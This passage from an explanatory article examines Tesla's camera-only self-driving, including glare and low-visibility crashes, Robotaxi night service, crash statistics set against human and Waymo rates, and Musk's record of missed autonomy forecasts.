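Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the harm glare does to its cameras. Musk has described a change in processing, not the new kind of sensor the name suggests. A normal camera turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture for people to look at by brightening shadows, compressing highlights, smoothing away noise and usually rounding each reading to one of 256 levels. Tesla's method skips that stage and gives the raw readings to the neural network.

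Raw sensor readings can preserve detail that a processed image loses. In the glare example, where scattered sunlight added 8,000 photons to every pixel, the pedestrian and the road still differed by 200 photons. A sensor that divides its range into 4,096 levels records that difference as about 82 levels. Rounding to 256 levels leaves about five, and compressing the highlights could reduce that to one or two. A network working from the raw readings therefore has a better chance of detecting the pedestrian.

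Raw readings can't recover detail the sensor never recorded. A saturated pixel gives the same value whether or not a pedestrian is there. Scattered sunlight adds noise, and no processing can tell which photons came from the sun. Direct photon counting also does nothing about dirt on the lens or light that fog has scattered before it reaches the car. "Eliminates" is therefore too strong, although the improvement could be large when the pixels aren't saturated.

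In July 2025 Tesla showed NHTSA data that, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), included measurements from low-visibility situations. A year later the agency was still asking which cars and software versions had the feature, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Version 15 of FSD may also respond to bad weather more sensibly. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written article based on public information, reports that Tesla adjusted the software's speed control in bad weather and that Musk endorsed one owner's account of driving in fog. Slowing down is the right response, but one owner's account is very little evidence that the car does it reliably.

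### Would radar have prevented the crashes?

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* points out that radar can detect obstacles beyond visual range. A car with radar could probably keep track of a moving vehicle that its cameras lost in glare or fog.

The radars Tesla removed were poor at detecting pedestrians. They would also have helped less with stopped vehicles, which many systems of that generation ignored, and it is unclear from NHTSA's summaries whether the undetected vehicles were moving. A modern imaging radar or a lidar would have had a better chance in glare, though lidar also loses range in thick fog.

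A disagreement between radar and cameras could also have warned the software that the cameras' view was poor. A camera-only car has to infer this from the quality of its images.

### What nine crashes can't show

Nine known crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. The rate would be one known crash per 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, or one per 11 million if it had driven 100 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a full answer would leave the rate uncertain.

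The count of crashes is also incomplete. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD switched on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. By October 2025 the agency had also opened a separate audit after finding many Tesla reports of crashes from several months or more earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Drivers also prevent crashes by taking over, and those cases rarely reach a regulator. However, investigators looked only for failures, so their files don't include the drives on which FSD slowed down in fog or handed over in good time.

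Human drivers also fail in these conditions. Crashes in fog kill several hundred people a year in the United States, and about three-quarters of the pedestrians who die on American roads are hit in the dark. Drivers squint into a low sun without slowing down. A fair test would compare FSD with human drivers on the same roads at the same times, but no public data allows that comparison.

Comparing the driver and the cameras separately also leaves out how they work together. A driver supervising FSD is supposed to be the backup, but a low sun can blind the driver and the cameras at the same moment, and fog affects both too. Supervision is therefore weakest in some of the conditions where the car most needs it.

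### Tests on closed tracks

Controlled tests can hold the conditions constant, but most have tested driver-assistance systems other than FSD. In 2019 the American Automobile Association drove four cars, including a Tesla Model 3 that still had radar, towards pedestrian dummies. At 20 miles per hour in daylight, the cars avoided hitting an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. After dark the systems were ineffective, so having radar as well as a camera did not solve the problem of pedestrians at night.

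In a test published in 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 models towards a crossing dummy in the dark at 25 miles per hour, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5, which combine a camera with radar, hit the dummy in most of their runs. The Subaru Forester, which uses only two forward cameras, hit it once. This shows that a camera-only system with good software can outperform a poor system that combines sensors. Some of the systems performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for drivers to see.

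In a March 2025 video, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes YouTube videos, drove a Tesla Model Y and a car fitted with a Luminar lidar towards a child-sized dummy. The Tesla stopped when he shone bright lights at it, but hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and in simulated heavy rain. The lidar car stopped in every case. Rober showed only a few runs and used Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, rather than FSD. The lidar car came from Luminar, which sells the sensor. The fog result is consistent with the way fog reduces contrast, but the test doesn't show how often FSD would fail.

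The Chinese car site Dongchedi staged motorway hazards for 36 models in July 2025, some of them at night. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six scenarios, the best result in the test, ahead of many cars with lidar. With so few attempts, luck could have changed the ranking, but lidar didn't guarantee that a car would avoid the hazard.

### Why Robotaxi closed at night

On 3 October 2026, just after Tesla moved Robotaxi's closing time in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, Musk gave a reason for the limited hours. He wrote that the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

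Potter explains in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that a grey animal on grey pavement under weak street lights gives a camera almost no usable information. An example with invented figures shows how this limits speed. Suppose a kitten 15 centimetres tall and 30 long stands side-on in the headlights, and its fur reflects 10% more light than the road. At 20 metres the earlier camera collects 20 photons per pixel from the road and 22 from the kitten. That difference is less than half the noise in one pixel, but the kitten covers 450 pixels, and averaging over them cuts the noise to about a ninth of the difference. At 40 metres each pixel gets a quarter of the light and the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels, so even after averaging, the difference is only about twice the noise. Patches and stains on the road could then easily hide the kitten.

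With the same delay and braking as before, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to stop, so it could stop in time. At 45 miles per hour it needs 39 metres and probably couldn't. The finer lidar described earlier would put about 18 points on the kitten at 40 metres and measure its height above the road without street lighting. People are much easier for a camera to detect because they are much larger, but a dark tyre lying on the road would raise a similar problem.

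The cars were already driving in the dark for nearly three hours a night, because the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 pm in early October and the service closed at 10 pm. Later hours may be harder because there is less light from shops and other traffic, and perhaps because more animals are about. Lambert notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, an hour later than the new closing time. But Tesla had an employee in every car then, and shorter hours may have been one of the concessions it made to remove them.

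The hours then lengthened quickly. In early September, Elluswamy expected round-the-clock service in about a month, once Tesla had added the next stage of version 15, according to 信報財經新聞's *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營*. Rockweew (2026) reported the October extensions in Austin, including one to midnight, in *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* and later in *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*. A promotional post by 奇闻风向标 (2026), *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点*, reported that the service ran until 2 a.m. in seven US cities at the start of November.

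| Date in 2026 | Service ran until | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | 10 pm | All cities |
| 2 October | 11 pm | Austin |
| 17 October | Midnight | Austin |
| 23 October | 1 am | Austin |
| 1 November | 2 am | Seven cities |
| 11 November | Round the clock | Dallas (Model Y) |

Tesla extended its hours in one city from a 10 pm close to all night in about six weeks. It has not said whether its cars can now detect a grey kitten in the dark, and it has published no tests of how well they detect animals at night. The longer hours could mean that the software improved, or that Tesla decided the remaining risk to pets was acceptable.

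## How safe are the driverless services, and how many miles would show it?

Serious crashes are rare, so a dangerous service can drive a long way without having one. The less often human drivers have a given kind of crash, the more miles a company must drive without one before its record is good evidence of safety.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a service averages r crashes of some kind per mile. If the crashes happen independently, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). When r = 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make a crash-free record even less likely, so after n miles without a crash, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Each crash raises this limit, to 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

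Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

n = 3 × 100 million / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A company would need about 11 billion miles to show that its service is 20% safer than human drivers, because telling two similar rates apart takes a lot of data.

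More common events can show how safe the services are in far fewer miles. The table gives approximate rates for human drivers. The death rate is from RAND, and the others are from figures that Tesla and Waymo have published for the cities they serve.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury | 16 | 18 million |
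| Crash with an airbag deployment | 130 | 2.3 million |
| Crash with any injury | 290 | 1 million |

Human drivers would have had three such events on average at each of these distances. A service with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of having none, so most services that are moderately safer than people would need to drive further. Common events also predict rare ones imperfectly. Deaths happen mostly at higher speeds, so a taxi service that keeps to slow streets could have many minor crashes but very few deaths.

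A change of software complicates the count, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

### Tesla's Robotaxi report

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's Robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 34.8% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash, assuming about 2.8 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, Tesla needed about 1.1 million miles before its claim was strong evidence of safety.

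Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. The report listed no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January, when Tesla first removed safety staff from some cars, and 18 October. According to a machine-written news brief from 刘, the cars drove 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in that time, and Tesla expected human drivers to have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

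With no injury crashes or airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate of each is 3/3.1, or about 1 per million miles. Tesla's figures for human drivers work out to 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles. If Tesla's counts and human rates are right, its cars did better than human drivers on both measures, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of no injury crashes and a 1.8% chance of no airbag deployments.

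The airbag result depends on accurate mileage. The brief lists California among the places covered, but Tesla isn't allowed to carry passengers there without a driver, so some of the 3.1 million miles may have had a human at the wheel. If only 2 million were unsupervised, the limit would be 1.5 per million miles, above the human airbag rate, but the injury result would still hold.

Tesla's other announcements suggest that most of the miles were unsupervised:

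| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | – |
| 3 September | 1 million | 14,000 |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | 37,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 61,000 |
| 2 December | Over 10 million | 153,000 |

The September totals come from Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog critical of Tesla. The total of 3.1 million fits the fleet's growth.

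The clean record doesn't cover the last total, 10 million miles, because more than two-thirds of those miles came after Tesla stopped counting. Dividing 3 by 10 million miles would give a limit of 0.3 per million, about a third of the limit the record supports. Kothari adds that Tesla didn't explain whether the 10 million included supervised or testing miles.

The record also covers easier hours than the present service. Robotaxi closed at midnight or earlier during the reporting period and did not run later until after 18 October. If Tesla's rates for human drivers include the hours after midnight, when more drivers are drunk or tired, those rates were easier for its cars to beat.

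### Crashes reported to the regulator

Companies that run automated cars must report crashes, including many minor ones, to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Motorhead counted 24 crashes involving Tesla's driverless Robotaxis through September, all since May. Most of these don't contradict Tesla's report, because a car can hit a pole without hurting anyone or setting off an airbag.

At least one injury report is harder to reconcile with it. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near a roadworks zone, and one of the two riders reported seeking medical care. Tesla filed the case as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The entry cites one report number and links to another, but Motorhead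 also lists one driverless crash with a hospitalisation. Tesla may have left out the Dallas case because the rider's account was unconfirmed, because the car hit a pothole rather than another road user, or because Tesla counts only injuries recorded by police.

Counting that rider would not change the conclusion. One injury in 3.1 million miles gives an upper limit of 4.7/3.1, or about 1.5 injuries per million miles, which is still about half the human rate Tesla used.

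*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a second possible case, a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Four of the eight Cybercabs in the reported crashes had no human supervisor aboard. The other four were test cars with steering wheels, including one in Austin, and it isn't clear which kind was in the 5-mile-per-hour crash. The fastest crash, at 53 miles per hour, involved a test car, and Tesla listed its injuries as unknown.

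Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues that this shows the Robotaxis are getting less safe, but the cars also drove much further, roughly 450,000 miles in August and a million in September by the totals above. They crashed once per 50,000 miles in August and once per 170,000 in September, though some September crashes may have reached NHTSA too late to be counted. Over the whole period, they crashed about once per 80,000 miles.

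Earlier, when every car carried a safety employee, Tesla had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. Two of them caused minor injuries, CBS News reported. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) relayed Electrek's estimate that this was nearly four times the human crash rate. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because its reports include very slow contacts that few people would report, such as one with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police.

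Some dangerous driving never results in a crash report. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. A car that speeds past a school every day may not hit a child for years, so regulators can't wait for crash statistics.

### What "unsupervised" covers

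Remote employees can still help Tesla's driverless cars. Engineers distinguish between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, such as which way to go round a closed lane, and the car does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Tesla uses remote driving to move stuck cars. Musk told shareholders in December that the software that would let owners recover a stuck Cybercab wasn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. This matters more for the Cybercab than for the Model Y because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, so an owner can't drive it out of a junction.

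Motorhead found five reports of Robotaxis that crashed while a remote employee was driving, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took over. Tesla still filed all five as crashes with its automated system switched on, and in two of the reports it didn't indicate that a remote employee was driving. The more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 include no similar case.

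We can't tell from these crashes how often remote driving goes wrong. Loynds notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ended safely wouldn't produce a crash report. Tesla has not published how many times its staff take control or how far they drive.

Remote help is also unlikely to explain Tesla's clean record at higher speeds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 33 metres in 2.5 seconds, the time assumed earlier for a driver to understand a warning and brake. A remote employee would need the same time, plus the time video takes to arrive, so the software has to prevent most fast crashes itself. But if people have to rescue the cars, the cars can't yet drive everywhere the service operates without human control, even if they always stop safely first.

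SAE's definition of Level 4 allows a person to move the car once it has stopped safely by itself. Motorhead accepts that remote driving alone doesn't disqualify Tesla from Level 4.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo has a far longer record than Tesla. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused, such as a car rear-ending a stopped Waymo.

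To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and traffic counts from the cities where its cars drive. They restrict these to passenger vehicles on surface streets, add an estimate of unreported injury crashes, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They then divide the crashes by the human mileage to get a rate per mile, and multiply that rate by Waymo's mileage.

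Waymo's data hub gives each reduction as both a percentage and a number of crashes, so the underlying counts can be calculated. If 95% fewer serious-injury crashes means 55 fewer, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. The table gives counts calculated this way for each outcome Waymo lists. The last column is a calculated 95% confidence interval that allows for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human rate.

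| Crash outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 94 | 6 or 7 | 93% | 85–98% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

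Chance alone can't explain these differences. Even the weakest result, for motorcyclists, is a reduction of at least 64%.

Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues also compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. They also found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, but there were so few of these that the confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. As the mileage has grown, that reduction has held up and the interval has narrowed.

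Waymo's employees wrote the study. Outsiders can check its crashes against the reports filed with NHTSA, but they have to trust Waymo's figure for how far its cars drove.

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without Waymo's correction for these crashes, the human rate would be about a third lower, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Airbag deployments are a better check because they are much less likely to go unreported, and Waymo's reduction in those is also 82%.

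The human average includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries would disappear if Waymo replaced a cross-section of today's driving, but not for a sober rider deciding between a robotaxi and a careful friend with a new car. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed part of this problem by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent-model cars. Liability claims mostly exclude crashes for which the other driver was responsible.

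The transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same locations, but a full comparison would also match the weather, the time of day and the type of trip. Some of its cars also travel empty, so they have no passengers who could get hurt. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't establish how safe its cars are on freeways.

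These objections would make the advantage smaller. But an 82% reduction means that the estimated human rate is more than five times Waymo's, so Waymo's estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, so even a record with no deaths at the end of March would not have met RAND's standard. The record includes at least one death if crashes are counted regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

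Crash statistics also omit some of the harm Waymo does, such as any delay a stopped robotaxi causes an ambulance. In a letter described below, two US senators cited a report that five Waymos had blocked emergency crews during a shooting.

### Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

Tesla's claims about its customers' cars concern a different system, in which a human supervises the computer. At its December shareholder meeting, the company said that cars using FSD have one-ninth as many major crashes per mile as the US average, one-seventh as many minor crashes and one-sixth as many crashes off the highway, according to 刘.

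On 28 May 2026, Reuters published an investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy into such claims. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up its findings in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They accused Tesla of choosing methods that systematically exaggerate FSD's advantage.

The senators' first objection is that Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Airbags don't deploy in many of those crashes, so the human figure includes less severe ones. If airbags deployed in half of them, correcting the comparison would reduce a ninefold advantage to 4.5 times. The senators noted that federal data has a separate category for airbag deployments.

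Tesla defends using the tow-away data, writing that it most closely matches the company's own tracking of major collisions and that a wider federal database consists mostly of minor crashes. It concedes that differences between the datasets could raise or lower the US average.

Car age also tilts the comparison in Tesla's favour. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, while most Teslas are far newer and have automatic emergency braking and other features that reduce crashes whether or not FSD is on.

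Road type can distort the figures even if the driving is equally safe. Suppose every driver has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.5 on other roads. If Americans drive a third of their miles on highways, they have 1.17 crashes per million miles overall. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported 58% of FSD miles on highways in October 2026. With that mix, the same driver would have 0.92 crashes per million miles, so FSD would seem 21% safer because of road type alone.

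Tesla gives separate figures for highways and other roads, which should remove most of this effect. But the federal data isn't split this way, so Tesla estimates the split from crashes involving its own manually driven cars. The off-highway comparison therefore depends on other drivers' crashes dividing between road types in the same way as Tesla owners' crashes.

The senators also criticised how Tesla attributes crashes to FSD. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla would count the crash as manual. Tesla also acknowledges that it may miss crashes when a car has no mobile signal or its communication equipment is damaged, and the most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy that equipment.

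Reuters also interviewed former Tesla employees who had labelled video from customers' cars. They described cars hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid roadworks and nearly striking children. One said they would not ride in a Robotaxi even if paid. These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often they happen, because Tesla's software picks out clips in which something went wrong.

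Tesla reasonably calls its comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct, since it removes the differences in car age, crash definition and data collection. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, and a driver who switches it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction adds those harder miles to the manual total.

The human supervisor is a larger problem when using these figures to judge unsupervised driving. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and that an attentive driver corrects 99 in 100. The car would crash once per million miles, which might be better than a person driving alone. Without the driver, it would crash 100 times as often. The published rate would be the same for software that makes a dangerous mistake every 500,000 miles and has an inattentive driver who corrects half of them.

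Critics' raw crash counts are no better as a measure of safety. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Four deaths would match the average US death rate if the cars had driven about 370 million miles with assistance on. A million American users would reach that total if each drove 370 assisted miles in the month, which is plausible. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the systems are dangerous, though matching the average wouldn't show that they are safe, because newer cars with a large share of highway miles should beat it.

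Motorhead found that from January to September, crashes with airbag deployments rose 160% from a year earlier on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414. Whether the crash rate rose depends on how much further the cars drove with assistance on. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and it describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. The senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions, and to explain why it lets Tesla redact crash details.

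### Would a safer Waymo show that lidar works?

Tesla's record is too short to show whether its Robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's cars. If Waymo's 82% reduction is applied to the human rates in Tesla's report, a service as safe as Waymo's would average about 0.7 airbag deployments and 1.6 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. It would have no airbag deployments about half the time and no injury crashes about one time in five. A service several times as dangerous could also have no airbag deployments over that distance. Tesla would need about 13 million miles without an airbag deployment to show a rate below Waymo's.

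The raw crash reports don't clearly show whether Tesla's or Waymo's cars are safer either. Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 reported crashes per million miles through September. Waymo and Zoox's 2,700 reports, divided by Waymo's 220 million miles alone, also come to about 12 per million. That overstates Waymo's rate, because the reports include Zoox's cars, supervised tests and crashes since March. NHTSA has also changed its reporting rules since 2021, so the two totals don't cover the same kinds of crash.

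Even if Waymo turned out to be twice as safe as Tesla, that would not show how much of the difference came from lidar, because the companies differ in other ways. Waymo uses detailed maps, which Tesla doesn't, and has been running cars without drivers since 2020. The companies trained different networks on different data. They also choose their own streets, speeds and hours, and their staff help the cars in different ways.

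Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's services in the same part of Austin at the same hours would remove the differences in roads and weather, but not those in maps, software and experience. Tesla's larger fleet could also have taught its network to handle situations that Waymo's cars rarely meet, which would narrow the safety gap even if lidar helped.

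## What did Tesla promise, and what arrived?

Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public that year, while Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026. Most of Musk's forecasts of unsupervised driving have missed by years. The dates Tesla has set since 2025 for its taxi service have slipped by weeks or months, though it sometimes met a date by delivering less than it had announced.

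### The dated promises

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver." It began selling the software as an option the same day, years before the software existed. The order page described short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla also released a video of a car driving through Californian streets, with a caption saying that the person at the wheel was there only for legal reasons. In testimony reported by Reuters in 2023, Elluswamy said Tesla had mapped the route in advance and made the video to show what it could build, rather than what customers' cars could do.

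The table lists the main promises since then. Musk made most of them on earnings calls, at Tesla's events and in recorded interviews. Where he named only a year, the table uses the end of that year as the target. "So far" means up to early December 2026.

| When and where | Claim | Target | Months ahead | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016, press call | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | 14 | Tesla never showed it; an owner supervised a similar drive around New Year 2026 | 8 years |
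| Feb 2018, earnings call | The same drive, in three to six months | Aug 2018 | 6 | As above | Over 7 years |
| Feb 2019, podcast | Owners can sleep on the way | End of 2020 | 22 | Not arrived | 6 years so far |
| Mar 2019, order page | Automatic driving on city streets | End of 2019 | 10 | Testers got it in Oct 2020, all North American buyers in Nov 2022 | 10 months, then 3 years |
| Apr 2019, investor event | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 20 | About 1,300 | 6 years so far |
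| July 2020, conference | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | 6 | Not arrived | 6 years so far |
| Dec 2020, interview | Level 5 | End of 2021 | 13 | Not arrived | 5 years so far |
| Jan 2022, earnings call | FSD safer than a human | End of 2022 | 11 | Not shown for FSD without a supervisor | 4 years so far |
| Apr 2023, earnings call | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 8 | Not arrived | 3 years so far |
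| Oct 2024, Cybercab launch | Unsupervised driving in the Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 15 | Not in customers' cars | 11 months so far |
| Jan 2025, earnings call | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | 5 | Opened on time with an employee in each car; first rides without one in Jan 2026 | 7 months |
| July 2025, earnings call | Rides available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | 5 | Parts of eight cities | 11 months so far |
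| July 2025, earnings call | Owners can add their cars to Robotaxi | End of 2026 | 17 | Tesla now says the second quarter of 2027 | 3 to 6 months, if the new date holds |
| Oct 2025, earnings call | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | 2 | First cars in Jan 2026, apparently the whole fleet by August | 3 weeks, then about 8 months |
| Oct 2025, earnings call | Robotaxi in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | 2 | Eight cities by Dec 2026 | 11 months |
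| Oct 2025, earnings call | Cybercab production begins | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Roughly on time | None |
| Oct 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, inside Robotaxi's areas | Second quarter of 2027 | 8 | Not yet due | – |
| Dec 2026, shareholder meeting | Unsupervised FSD able to run worldwide | End of 2027 | 13 | Not yet due | – |

Musk attached conditions to several of these promises. The goal of serving half the population, for example, depended on regulators' approval. Even with that condition, it was far beyond what Tesla could have reached in five months. Its Robotaxis had driven just over 7,000 miles in Austin at the time, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. Even if Tesla now served every resident of Texas and Florida, it would reach about one American in six.

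### Did the forecasts get closer?

Twelve forecasts in the table concern unsupervised driving in the kind of car a customer can own. The predicted date was 13.5 months away on average in the first six forecasts and 12 months away in the last six. If Tesla had been approaching a fixed date, the remaining time would have shrunk by about 12 months each year. Instead, between October 2016 and December 2026, the target moved from the end of 2017 to the end of 2027, a delay of ten years in just over ten years.

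The averages depend somewhat on which of Musk's many statements are included and on the time of year he made them. He usually promised something for "this year" or "next year", which means 11 or 23 months ahead in January but 2 or 14 in October. Neither problem explains why he kept pushing the dates back.

The other forecasts about Tesla's own cars and factory were more accurate. Tesla started building Cybercabs roughly when it said it would, and removed the first safety employees in Austin three weeks after its deadline. Those forecasts covered only two to eight months, and engineers could check their progress against a particular city or production line. Their accuracy is some reason to take the newest date more seriously than the old ones, at least for the service areas where Tesla already runs cars without drivers.

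### Promises that became smaller

Tesla has also changed its promise. When a shareholder asked when customers' cars would drive unsupervised, Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 and described owners adding their cars to Tesla's managed fleet (Lambert, 2026). An owner's car would therefore drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi operates. In October that meant parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes away from highways. An owner in Ohio who paid for the software in 2016 would still not get unsupervised driving on that date.

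Tesla's 2019 plan for a million robotaxis included owners renting out their cars. *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own* (Mathews, 2025) reported a version of this idea that Musk expected in 2026. Buyers also thought their cars would drive them anywhere, and Tesla has narrowed that private use.

Six weeks after Elluswamy's answer, Musk made a much wider promise. According to the Chinese news service 财联社, he told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised FSD would be able to run worldwide in 2027, subject to government approval. He gave no date for letting owners operate their own fleets, although Elluswamy's date had depended on that. Buyers can't tell from the two statements which product they will get next year.

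The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025, the month Musk had promised, but it took only invited riders and every car had a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla met the deadline for a ride service, but if the promise was a service that needed nobody in the car to watch the road, the first such rides came seven months late and most of the fleet took longer.

When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he said it would cost less than $30,000. Tesla began inviting some customers to buy one in November 2026 at $29,990, plus $299 a month for self-driving, 刘 reports. Five years of payments would add $17,940, and an owner can't avoid the fee by driving the car manually.

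In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) quotes Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, saying that Tesla was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. In December, Musk promised to deliver a few that month. The software for personal use was still one or two weeks from release, so early buyers might get a car that couldn't yet drive.

### What Tesla delivered

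Tesla has delivered much more than it could in 2016, and the table gives the main steps.

| Date | What arrived |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot, with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control |
| April 2020 | Response to traffic lights and stop signs |
| October 2020 | Supervised driving on city streets, for a small group of testers |
| November 2022 | The same, for every buyer in the United States and Canada |
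| March 2024 | The name FSD (Supervised), and wide release of the first end-to-end version |
| 22 June 2025 | Robotaxi opens in Austin with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | A ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with drivers |
| 22 January 2026 | First Austin rides without a monitor |
| By July 2026 | Robotaxi in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, as well as Texas |
| 3 September 2026 | Cybercabs begin service in Austin |
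| 21 November 2026 | Version 15 of FSD begins reaching customers in North America |
| December 2026 | Robotaxi in eight cities, with more than 10 million miles in total |

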